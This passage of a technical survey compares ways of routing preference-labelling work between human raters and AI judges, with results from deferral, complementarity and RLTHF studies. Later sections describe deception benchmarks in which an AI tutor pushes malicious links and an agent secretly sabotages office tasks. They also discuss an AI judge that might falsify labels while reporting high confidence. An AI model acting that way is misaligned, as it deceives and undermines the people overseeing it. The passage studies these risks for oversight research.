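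| Noise | Hard cutoff | Fading | Ordinary learning to defer | Unfamiliar cases to a random expert | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Both new methods beat ordinary learning to defer at every noise level. Under high noise, ordinary learning to defer reduced cost by only about 3% relative to random deferral, while the hard cutoff reduced it by about 21%. The hard cutoff also did better under high noise than under low noise, presumably because heavily corrupted applications are easier to spot. A supervised model that gradually learns to make subtler mistakes would produce the opposite case, where examples become much harder to judge without looking very different.

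Both methods also assume that humans handle unfamiliar examples better than the AI does. Pearson's experts were simulated, with error rates set by a formula based on the application's features and a fraud score, so the experiment can't show whether real analysts would do as well on the corrupted applications. If the unfamiliar examples are advanced proofs and the humans are crowd workers, sending all the proofs to the workers could make the labels worse.

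Attackers can also make inputs unusual on purpose. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) covers adversarial attacks on deferral systems and defences against them.

### Raters who tire or improve

Suppose a human rater is right on 90% of weak-region examples in the first half of a working session and 60% in the second half. A router that uses the 75% average sends the rater these examples for the whole session. A router that tracks the decline in accuracy would switch in the second half to the AI judge, which is right 65% of the time. This would raise accuracy in the region from 75% to 77.5%, and overall accuracy by half a percentage point. If the rater's accuracy fell only from 80% to 70%, tracking the decline would gain nothing, because the rater would still be more accurate than the AI judge in the second half.

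Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use the term "temporal crossing" for the moment when the worse supervisor becomes the better one. Their system can change its routing at that point. One version has a separate deferral output for each position in a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one example to the next and also takes as input whether the expert's last checked answer was correct. The baseline is standard learning to defer, which ignores time.

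For their main experiment, they looked for drift among 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the first half of the session to the second for 18 of them, half of whom had passed the attention checks. Mou and colleagues picked three of the 18 and simulated experts whose accuracy followed the same curves:

| Accuracy of the whole system | Sharp decline late in the session | Brief lapse, then recovery | Slow decline, partial recovery |
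|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output per position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no feedback on the expert | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The last row is the most useful for a labelling pipeline. Feedback requires correct labels, which preference data rarely have. Yet removing the feedback lowered the score by at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned when each rater tends to get worse. A developer can record a rater's position in the session for free.

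This only works if the pattern repeats. When Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by a further 15 points for five steps, the recurrent network's lead over the baseline shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for the first rater, from 2.2 to 0.7 for the second and from 0.9 to 0.15 for the third. Feedback helped more during these dips, with a gain of up to 0.58 points. In sessions longer than those in training, the network could do worse than the baseline, by 1.6 points in one case. The version with separate outputs reused its last output and stayed ahead in every test.

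The researchers also replayed the three workers' real answers. The recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the baseline, although the last gain was within the margin of error. The replay is a stronger test than the simulation in one respect, because real answers reflect which images a person finds difficult and simulated ones don't. But the accuracy curves came from the same 200 answers per worker, so the replay can't show whether a worker who tired after 120 images would do so again on another day.

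How often this matters depends on the size of the drift. The 18 workers with a large decline were only 0.7% of the total, but the task was easy, with average human accuracy at 94.9%. Harder work may tire people more. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

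Their chest X-ray experiment is less encouraging about the typical case. They took the pattern of decline over a working week from a study of radiology residents and scaled it to the accuracy range of real radiologists. At that scale, the drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified it until the expert's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, which they call a stress test. The system's average AUROC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) then rose from 0.792 to about 0.836.

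Raters can also improve with practice, as fact-checkers might. In a test on hate speech, one simulated expert started at 65% accuracy and improved with experience. The recurrent network beat the baseline by 0.9 points with this expert, compared with about 1.3 points for two experts who tired. A router that rarely uses a rater may never detect such an improvement, because it gets results only for the examples it sends. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

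### Raters the router has never seen

Crowd workers come and go, so a router's estimate of $p_H$ often describes people who have left. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, build a short profile of each new expert instead. The expert labels some examples with known answers, and the system estimates the expert's accuracy on each class. With $t$ correct answers out of $n$ and a uniform prior, the estimate is

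$$\mu = \frac{t+1}{n+2}$$

A person who gets 12 of 15 right has an estimated accuracy of 76%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. In training, the system discounts each expert by one standard deviation, so this person would count as 66% accurate. The discount shrinks as the person labels more examples.

The router receives only numbers, such as the model's confidence in its top answer and the expert's estimated accuracy on that class, and not the names of the classes or experts. It can therefore apply the same comparison to a specialist in class 3 and a specialist in class 5. A router that had instead learned to send class 3 examples to a certain kind of expert would have no rule for using the class 5 specialist.

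Strong and colleagues tested this on four sets of medical images. Each simulated expert was always right on one class. On other classes, it knew the answer with probability $p$ and guessed otherwise. The unfamiliar experts specialised in classes that no expert in training had specialised in. The table shows results for the most specialised experts, with $p = 0.2$. Each figure is the system's accuracy averaged over all deferral rates, from sending nothing to the experts to sending everything.

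| Images | Earlier method, familiar experts | Earlier method, unfamiliar experts | New method, familiar experts | New method, unfamiliar experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 74% | 65% | 76% | 75% |
| Blood cells | 82% | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Retinal scans | 70% | 62% | 69% | 69% |
| Liver tumours | 84% | 66% | 85% | 82% |

The earlier method learns a compressed summary of each expert from the same kind of sample. It did no better with unfamiliar experts on these data than a simple baseline built on the experts' most common answer. When $p$ was 0.8, which made experts good at almost everything, the new method's lead with unfamiliar experts shrank to 0–3 points. Profiles are therefore worth using mainly when raters have very different strengths.

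A later version, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, attributes the earlier failure to shortcuts that a router learns when each class has a fixed position in its inputs. It also reports gains with real human annotators on ImageNet-16H, a set of everyday photographs.

Class profiles don't carry over directly to preference data. When raters choose between answers A and B, no rater specialises in "A", so the developer would have to profile raters by topic instead. With 20 topics and 15 checked comparisons on each, every new rater would first have to label 300 comparisons, which takes 12 hours at 25 an hour. That is reasonable for a specialist on a long contract but not for a crowd worker who stays for an afternoon.

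*No Need for Learning to Defer?* also uses a small assessment set for each expert and avoids retraining when experts change. It reports needing up to 91.3% fewer expert labels than trained routers, but leaves experts whose performance changes over time to future work. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* addresses changes in which experts are available. Its training loss excludes experts who are unavailable in a given round, so experts can come and go between rounds.

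### A new task or a new AI judge

A confidence threshold can fail badly when the developer reuses it on a new task. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested this on 18 tasks with 7,977 items, and used 15 of the tasks for their main comparisons. The AI annotator was Jev, a "decision model", which picks from a fixed list of labels and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. They measured how accurate Jev was on the items where its confidence was at least 0.9:

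| Task | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 or above |
|---|---|
| Figurative language | 97.5% |
| Features of Indian English dialect | 92.2% |
| Changes in word meaning | 90.9% |
| Median task | 81.5% |
| Power relations between Wikipedia editors | 64.4% |
| Predicting toxic conversations | 61.1% |
| Empathy in peer-support conversations | 38.3% |

On the empathy task, the AI labeled 78% of items with confidence of at least 0.9. The accuracy of those labels was hardly better than the base rate of 37.1% for the whole task, so confidence carried almost no information. Suppose a developer had validated the 0.9 threshold on figurative language, where only 2.5% of confident labels were wrong, and then used it on 1,000 empathy items. The router would have accepted 780 AI labels, about 480 of them wrong.

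A stronger AI would probably not have helped. On empathy, all 19 ordinary language models in the study scored below the random baseline of 33.3 in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the categories. But an older, smaller model trained on human-labelled examples had reached 71.6. The human labels therefore followed a learnable pattern that the newer models missed, perhaps because the researchers who designed the task meant something specific by empathy. Routing uncertain items from one AI to another would not have provided good supervision on this task, but a trained human annotator might have.

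It was also hard to guess where confidence would fail. Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that Jev would be unusually badly calibrated on Indian English, because models often do poorly on dialects. Its calibration error there was instead the lowest of all 22 models in the main comparison, at 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on the other short-text tasks.

On many tasks, confidence was still useful for deciding which items needed a second judgment. Of the 14 tasks with any confident items, six had label accuracy above 85% on those items. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's labels at confidence 0.8 or above and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the combination cost 56% as much as Gemini alone and had a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with Gemini's 67.8%. With Gemma 4 31B as the partner and a threshold of 0.5, the pair reached 63.8%, slightly better than Gemma's 62.6%, because the two models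 made different mistakes. A developer can save money on average but still get a very bad dataset for one task.

The study also shows the risk of replacing the AI judge while keeping the old confidence threshold. On the median task, 9.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers had a stated confidence of at least 0.9, and 94.2% of those were right. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 86.2% of answers met the same threshold, but only 63.7% of those were right. Switching from Sonnet to Luna would multiply coverage by about nine, but it would also raise the error rate among the accepted AI labels from 5.8% to 36.3%, even with the same examples and human raters.

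This is the easiest kind of shift to repair. The developer can run the new judge on the old fitting set, whose human labels and correct labels are still valid as long as the raters and the examples remain typical. A router with separate predictors for the AI and the human needs a new predictor only for the AI, while a router with a single score has to be refitted. Neither change requires new human labels.

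### When both supervisors get worse together

Most of the benchmarks above make one supervisor worse and leave the other unchanged. Mou and colleagues change the expert but keep the images the same. Pearson corrupts the inputs and assumes that the experts can still handle them. A good router then has a better supervisor to send the example to.

As a supervised model trains, its mistakes can change in ways that make both the human and AI judges less accurate. Suppose its early mistakes are arithmetic slips and its later ones are plausible but false assumptions. On the examples where the AI judge is weak, its accuracy might fall from 65% to 60%, while the humans' falls from 75% to 55%. The router should then leave these examples to the AI judge, but if their topic, length and AI confidence look the same as before, it will keep sending them to humans. A detector for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't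 help, because nothing it measures has changed.

Pearson describes a similar problem in fraud detection, where fraudsters adapt to the system meant to catch them. Reinforcement learning likewise adapts the supervised model to its supervision, so the routed labels can cause part of the shift. In the earlier test by Jung and colleagues, a cascade still met its targets on answers from new chatbots. This is reassuring about ordinary differences between models, but those chatbots had not been trained to score well with that cascade.

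None of the experiments in this section trains a model on the routed labels. Most use images, medical data or simulated experts, and even the text annotation study has one fixed reference label per item. The simulated experts' errors also follow conveniently simple patterns. In the image test by Mou and colleagues, the expert's accuracy depends only on the position in the session, while Strong and colleagues give each expert perfect accuracy on one class. A fluent answer may mislead both a real rater and the AI judge, and neither simulation includes such shared errors. The benchmarks show that routers can adapt to several kinds of change when a better supervisor exists and its strengths follow a pattern the router can learn. They do not show how often these conditions hold when supervisors compare a strong model's answers.

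### From checkable to uncheckable examples

A router fitted on checkable tasks may later have to choose between human and AI supervision for research proposals or ethical advice. There may be no correct labels to collect for these tasks, whereas every other shift in the table can in principle be measured by collecting correct labels on the new data.

An AI judge's lead over humans on checkable examples may overstate its lead on examples that can't be checked. The AI can often repeat a calculation or run code to check an answer, but it can't do either with a research proposal. Humans also lose some of their tools on such examples, though, and the checkable data don't show whether AI judges or humans lose more.

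A developer can still test the router's estimates for contradictions. Suppose one of two answers really is better, even if nobody can prove which. When the human and the AI judge disagree, exactly one of them is right. The difference between their accuracies is then

$$p_{AI} - p_H = P(\text{only the AI is right}) - P(\text{only the human is right})$$

The two probabilities on the right add up to the disagreement rate $D$, so the difference must lie between $-D$ and $D$. If the router estimates that the AI judge is 30 points more accurate than the human on research proposals, but they disagree on only 20% of them, the estimate must be wrong unless sampling error explains the gap. Labelling 200 random comparisons gives a rough estimate of $D$ and takes 8 hours at 25 an hour, or longer for specialists.

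This test can only rule out impossible estimates. If the two supervisors disagree on 40% of the proposals, the AI judge could be anywhere from 40 points better to 40 points worse. A low disagreement rate doesn't mean the labels are good either, since the two supervisors may make the same mistakes.

The developer can also rehearse the move by hiding the answers to some checkable tasks, fitting the router on the others, and then scoring it with the hidden answers. Ibrahim and Zaki's study gives a rough idea of what to expect, since the same 0.9 threshold gave at least 85% accuracy on fewer than half of the tasks. SCOPE missed its error target on a harder benchmark, which shows that difficulty matters as well as subject. But even the hardest tasks in such a rehearsal have answer keys, so it can't test the main risk of the real move, which is that the new tasks have none.

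Ibrahim and Zaki recommend collecting a small set of reference labels for each new concept before trusting a confidence threshold on it. For research proposals, those labels would have to come from experts' opinions. The developer could then measure how well each supervisor agrees with the experts, but would still need some other reason to think the experts are right.

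## Experiments with human raters judging AI outputs

Two studies had crowd workers label the examples that a router would send to people, and compared the result with the AI working alone. Jain and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, found a clear gain on one fact-checking task. In 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) found almost no gain across a wider range of tasks. Rishub Jain helped lead the first study and directed the second, so different ideas about how to do routing are unlikely to explain the contrast.

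### Fact-checking one sentence at a time

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on human-written examples of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 crowd workers checked the same sentences without the AI's help.

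The AI judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote.) On the 280 sentences where the AI judge was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%, as calculated earlier with the gain formula.

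The gain is about 30 more correct labels across the 280 sentences. The majority vote used about 5.5 ratings per sentence, or about 1,540 in total, so each additional correct label took about 51 ratings. At the first wave's pace of 25 ratings an hour, that is about two hours of work.

Jain and colleagues picked the threshold of 0.62 because it gave close to the highest accuracy on these 1,918 sentences, and then reported the accuracy on the same sentences, so some of the gain may be luck. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI judge, which means the result doesn't depend on that exact value. In a later wave, the same threshold worked again with fresh human ratings. But the sentences and AI labels were the same, so that wave could only rule out luck in the human ratings.

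### Showing raters the AI's work

The next question was whether the AI judge could help the humans on the sentences it was unsure about. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone gave some reason for hope, because human-AI teams did best when the humans were stronger than the AI, as they were on these sentences.

For the second wave, Jain and colleagues divided their workers into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI judge's output. The table shows how often a single rater was right on the 280 sentences. The 45% is not in the paper but can be calculated from the other figures.

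| What raters saw | AI judge right | AI judge wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The last row shows that raters relied too much on the AI judge's verdict. Where the AI judge was wrong, raters who saw the verdict did worse than raters who saw nothing. On-screen warnings that the output could be misleading did not prevent this, and neither did doubling the pay of raters who got at least 80% right. Search results and quotations helped where the AI judge was right and did no harm where it was wrong, presumably because a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

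Raters in another group saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, and the raters had to read twice as much text as raters in any other group.

If the table's rates held for other sentences, showing raters the AI judge's verdict would beat showing them only the evidence where the judge is right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the judge alone would do better than a single rater with either kind of help, so there are almost no sentences on which a developer should want a rater to see the verdict.

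The evidence that quotations help is moderate. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the best result among nine formats. If none of the formats had any effect and the tests were independent, the lowest p-value would still be 0.023 or less about a fifth of the time.

### When raters get better

A follow-up experiment collected enough evidence-assisted ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, bringing overall accuracy to 91.3%. This is the study's best result, but it combines the effects of the evidence, the voting and the raters' experience, since anyone from the earlier waves could take part. Comparing the waves side by side helps separate these effects. Figures marked "about" come from the gain formula.

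| Who labelled the 280 sentences | Accuracy on them | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| One rater, no help, second wave | 67.3% | about 88.7% |
| Majority, no help, first wave | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| One rater, evidence, second wave | 73.3% | about 89.6% |
| One rater, no help, third wave | 74.1% | 89.7% |
| Majority, no help, third wave | about 78% | 90.3% |
| Majority, evidence, follow-up | 84.5% | 91.3% |

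By the third wave, many of the workers had practised this task and similar ones. A single rater without help was about as accurate as a single rater with evidence had been in the second wave. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The majority vote gave 90.5% overall accuracy with evidence and 90.3% without it. Showing the full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered single-rater accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

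Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target". The raters who kept coming back may have been better from the start, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. Either way, a developer who had measured the benefit of evidence only once, in the second wave, would have kept providing it after it stopped helping. Raters also took longer per sentence with every format of help.

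### A wider set of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether the result extends beyond fact-checking. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, logic puzzles, long documents, web research and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. About 420 crowd workers also answered, with at least three per question. The workers could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

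Xu and colleagues dropped one source from the routing tests because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and reported results only on the other 952. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier study.

| Source | Test questions | Human majority | AI alone | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
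| FACTS Search (web research) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (long documents) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
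| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three in web research and one in science. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from zero. Xu and colleagues put its statistical power at 5.4%, meaning that a study of this size would detect a true gain of 0.4 points 5.4% of the time. At the usual 5% false-positive rate, it would find an effect almost as often if there were none. Their plan had called for 1,500 questions to detect a gain as large as the one in the fact-checking study.

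The raters were lay people, who had little chance of judging graduate-level chemistry correctly, and the only AI was a small model from 2025. Specialists might have corrected more of the model's errors on the science questions, though a stronger model would have made fewer errors to correct.

### What perfect routing could have gained

On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the human majority was right. A router that sent exactly those questions to humans would have reached 77.8%. Together with the two overall accuracies, this figure fixes the other three groups:

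| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority right | 41.0% | 8.9% |
| Human majority wrong | 27.9% | 22.2% |

The humans would have corrected the AI on some questions, but on three times as many they would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A router that can't tell these two groups apart should therefore keep nearly all of the AI's answers. The fitted routers kept 93–99% of them and captured about a twentieth of the possible gain.

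Low confidence was a poor guide to the questions where humans could help. Xu and colleagues looked separately at the 122 test questions on which the AI was least confident within each source. Perfect routing within this group would have corrected 19 answers, adding 2 points on the whole test set. Perfect routing across all 952 questions would have corrected about 85 (8.9%), so sending humans only the least confident eighth would have missed roughly 66 correctable errors.

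Any real router would probably fall short of 77.8%, though, because some of the humans' right answers were lucky guesses, which can't be predicted from the question. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing separate coins. Each is right half the time, but at least one is right on 75% of the questions. A perfect router, which always picks a right answer if there is one, would score 75%, while a real router could only score 50%.

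Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the least confident questions. When raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, single-rater accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from the 46 questions the AI answered correctly, where raters improved by 17.4 points. On the 76 questions the AI got wrong, raters improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Over-reliance was milder here than in the fact-checking study, because the suggestions mostly failed to help on the questions the AI got wrong but did not make raters less accurate.

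The other method split each question into subtasks and asked humans only about the ones where the AI was unsure. It helped with web research, where questions often break down into separate look-ups, but overall raters using it scored 26.3%, slightly below unaided raters. On the deception tasks it got every question wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI judging the transcript split the question into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

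### Deception and confident mistakes

Of the study's tasks, the deception tasks most closely resemble supervising a strong model. Raters read a transcript and decided whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, an assistant posing as a tutor tries to get the user to do something unsafe. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an office task and may secretly sabotage something. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for false answers.

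Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring the AI's confidence on these transcripts. The best had an AUROC of 0.52, so a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 52% of the time. Recalibration can't fix this, because it doesn't move right verdicts above wrong ones in the confidence ranking.

The human and AI errors followed different patterns. In Hidden Agenda, humans caught social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as disguised links. A router given the type of threat might have done well where one given only the confidence could not. However, Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards and did not test it on new transcripts.

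In SHADE-Arena, humans and the AI disagreed on 60% of transcripts. Xu and colleagues call this a great opportunity for complementarity, but it may be smaller than it looks. Two raters as accurate as the humans and the AI would disagree on about 51% of transcripts if their errors were independent. Sabotage succeeded in 71 of the 106 transcripts, so a rater who always answered "suspicious" would have scored 67%, better than either the humans or the AI. The answer key may also be at fault, because it counts a transcript as harmless if the agent finished its official task but not the sabotage, so a rater who noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong.

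### Why the two studies differ

On fact-finding, the most similar task in the two studies, the AI was right on about 87% of items in both, and routing added 1.6 points. That gain is only three questions out of 180 in the later study, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that held-out thresholds are not the main reason for the smaller overall gain. Most of the difference in overall gain comes from the other tasks.

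Humans were further behind the AI on those tasks. Across all sources in the later study, the human majority trailed the AI by 19 points, compared with 7 in the fact-checking study. Raters in the later study also did worse where they were needed most, on low-confidence items that the AI got wrong. A single unaided rater was right on 61.5% of these items in the fact-checking study and 19.3% in the later one.

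Part of that contrast comes from the format. A sentence is either accurate or inaccurate, so a rater who disagrees with a wrong AI verdict is right. With ten options or a free-text answer, a rater can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Preference data usually compares two answers, so it resembles fact-checking in this respect. But lay raters may do no better than chance when the answers concern graduate-level chemistry, in which case the easier format doesn't help.

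The confidence scores also differed. Jain and colleagues used a single task, on which agreement among repeated samples tracked accuracy fairly well. A developer whose comparisons range from arithmetic to deception is in a situation more like that of Xu and colleagues, and should expect confidence to track accuracy on some topics and be uninformative on others.

### Weighing answers by confidence

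A developer could also avoid choosing a supervisor in advance, by collecting both labels and weighing them by confidence. Yáñez and colleagues did this on the neuroscience task described earlier, where adding a human improved every team of models. The participants were 171 neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models, and the test used 100 published abstracts. The method computes

$$P(\text{first version is real}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M)}}$$

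where $x_H$ is the human's confidence, positive if the human chose the first version and negative otherwise, and $x_M$ is the same for the model. The weights $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to other abstracts, and reflect how accurate and well calibrated each party is. The formula takes seconds to fit, against 12 to 13 days for the Bayesian method it replaces.

Combining the judgments of one human and one AI is similar to routing each example to one of them. Suppose the AI prefers answer A with 65% confidence and the human prefers B with 75% confidence, with both calibrated and their errors independent. In log-odds for A, the AI contributes +0.62 and the human −1.10, so the combined judgment favours B with a probability of 62%. When the two disagree on a two-way choice, and the formula has no built-in lean towards either answer, it chooses the answer of whichever judge has the greater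 weighted confidence. A router that knew both confidences would choose the same label.

Averaging adds a probability, which a developer could use to train the reward model instead of a bare label. If both had preferred A, that probability would be 85% instead of 62%. With three or more parties, averaging can also produce different labels, since two hesitant judges can outvote a confident one.

Using raters' confidence takes more human effort, because a human has to judge an example before anyone knows how confident that human is. Xu and colleagues tested rules that used the raters' stated confidence alongside the AI's, and these got one more question right out of 952 than a threshold on the AI's confidence alone. The neuroscience task was much more favourable to human input, because the raters were experts, each item had two options, and Yáñez and colleagues had picked models that were only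 slightly better than the humans. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and experts might add much less to a current model.

### Judging research proposals

The AI was better than the humans on average in both routing studies, but worse on the TASTE benchmark of Baig and colleagues. The best model agreed with experienced AI safety researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of research proposals, while other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%. The other models scored between 41% and 60%, and with so few pairs each score is uncertain by about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

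Baig and colleagues generated the proposals from prompts that described a research problem. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although raters were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those pairs.

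Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the finding matters for routing because preference data nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. It also shows that human labels can help without routing any pairs to humans, since the researchers' labels revealed a systematic mistake that hiding the prompt partly corrected.

Human judgment was expensive and noisy here too. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to misread proposals and 23% to different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but settling the differing expectations would require running the experiments. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' forum post objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal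 and that the models also had few resources. The 77% and the 60% may therefore both understate what a careful judge could do.

### Reasons to keep human labels

Jain and colleagues expect AI judges to keep specific weak spots even where they are better than humans overall, which would be a reason to keep using human labels. The experiments test this argument directly. The fact-checking study found such a weak spot and used it. The later study found that humans could correct 8.9% of the AI's answers, but confidence failed to identify most of them. The AI had weak spots in both studies, and the harder problem was finding them before knowing the right answers.

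Jain and colleagues add that a mixed team may be harder to exploit, because a supervised model that learns to fool an AI judge might still fail to fool people, and one that learns to fool people might fail to fool the AI judge. None of these experiments trained a model against its raters, so they don't test this. The over-reliance results suggest that the mixed team would be more robust only if the humans judged without seeing the AI judge's verdict. Raters who see the verdict tend to repeat its mistakes, so an answer that fools the AI judge would often fool them too.

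Another argument for involving humans is that people's values change, and Jain and colleagues doubt that an AI could work out what humans want in completely new situations without asking them. Neither routing study can test this, because every item has a fixed reference answer. TASTE comes closer because its reference is a group of people's preferences, which the models predicted badly. But the proposals resembled existing research, so the result is weak evidence about new situations. The argument also doesn't require humans to label individual examples, since they could write the principles an AI judge applies or supply the labels used to train and test it.

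Jain and colleagues think developers should not fully trust AI judges without better ways to monitor them, because a judge might deliberately sabotage the labels. This concern would apply even to a judge with a perfect record, since a judge that planned to sabotage important labels later could behave well on every test. A router that relies on the judge's confidence gives no protection, because the judge could report high confidence on the labels it had falsified. A developer with this worry needs humans to check some confident labels too, even though human work improves accuracy least on those labels, on average.

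## Experiments that train models on routed labels

More accurate labels are useful only if they improve the model trained on them, and they don't always. Suppose 10,000 labels are wrong and human raters correct 1,600 of them. The reward model is still trained on about five uncorrected errors for every correction, and it may go on learning the errors. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback) and designed their method around it.

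### Finding suspect labels with a reward model

RLTHF begins with an AI judge, GPT-4o in the main experiments, which labels every comparison. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, applies it to the same comparisons and computes for each one

$$\Delta r = r(\text{answer the AI judge preferred}) - r(\text{other answer})$$

A large positive $\Delta r$ means the reward model agrees with the label. If $\Delta r$ is near zero or negative, the label doesn't fit the pattern the reward model learned from the other comparisons. Suppose the AI judge preferred the warm, wrong answer about the Moon but preferred the correct answer in most similar comparisons. The reward model will then probably score the correct answer higher, so $\Delta r$ is negative and the label looks suspect.

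The developer sorts all comparisons by $\Delta r$ and repeats four steps:

1. Flip the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, since the reward model disagrees with them strongly.
2. Have humans label the next comparisons, starting where the flipping stops.
3. Build a new training set from the human labels and the AI labels that the reward model agrees with.
4. Train a new reward model on this set and sort again.

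To save human work, the loop runs on a random quarter of the dataset, and humans label 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then relabels the whole dataset. The supervised model therefore learns mostly from the labels of a reward model that was trained on both the AI judge's labels and the humans' labels.

This router doesn't need the AI judge to report its confidence. It finds labels that are inconsistent with the judge's other labels, so it can miss mistakes that the judge makes consistently. If the judge consistently prefers warmth, the reward model learns to prefer it too, and the wrong labels end up at the top of the list. As a small safeguard, RLTHF has humans check a sample from the top of the list. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 comparisons on the larger of the two datasets. It would expose a judge that had misunderstood the whole task,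 but could easily miss an error confined to one topic.

### Back-off and amplification

Two settings keep the remaining AI errors from outweighing the human corrections. The back-off ratio controls how many doubtful AI labels the developer leaves out of the next training set. A higher ratio makes the data cleaner but less varied. Xu and colleagues set it to 60% for three rounds and then lowered it in steps to 10%. The amplification ratio is the number of copies of each human-labelled comparison in the training set, normally four.

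The numbers at the start of this section roughly match the first round on the HH-RLHF preference data. Using four copies of each human label turns 1,600 labels into 6,400, and back-off removes many of the 8,400 or more errors among the AI labels.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, tested these settings with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the AI judge. The figures are the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons:

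| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds, no human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Five rounds, human labels but neither setting | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Five rounds, full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

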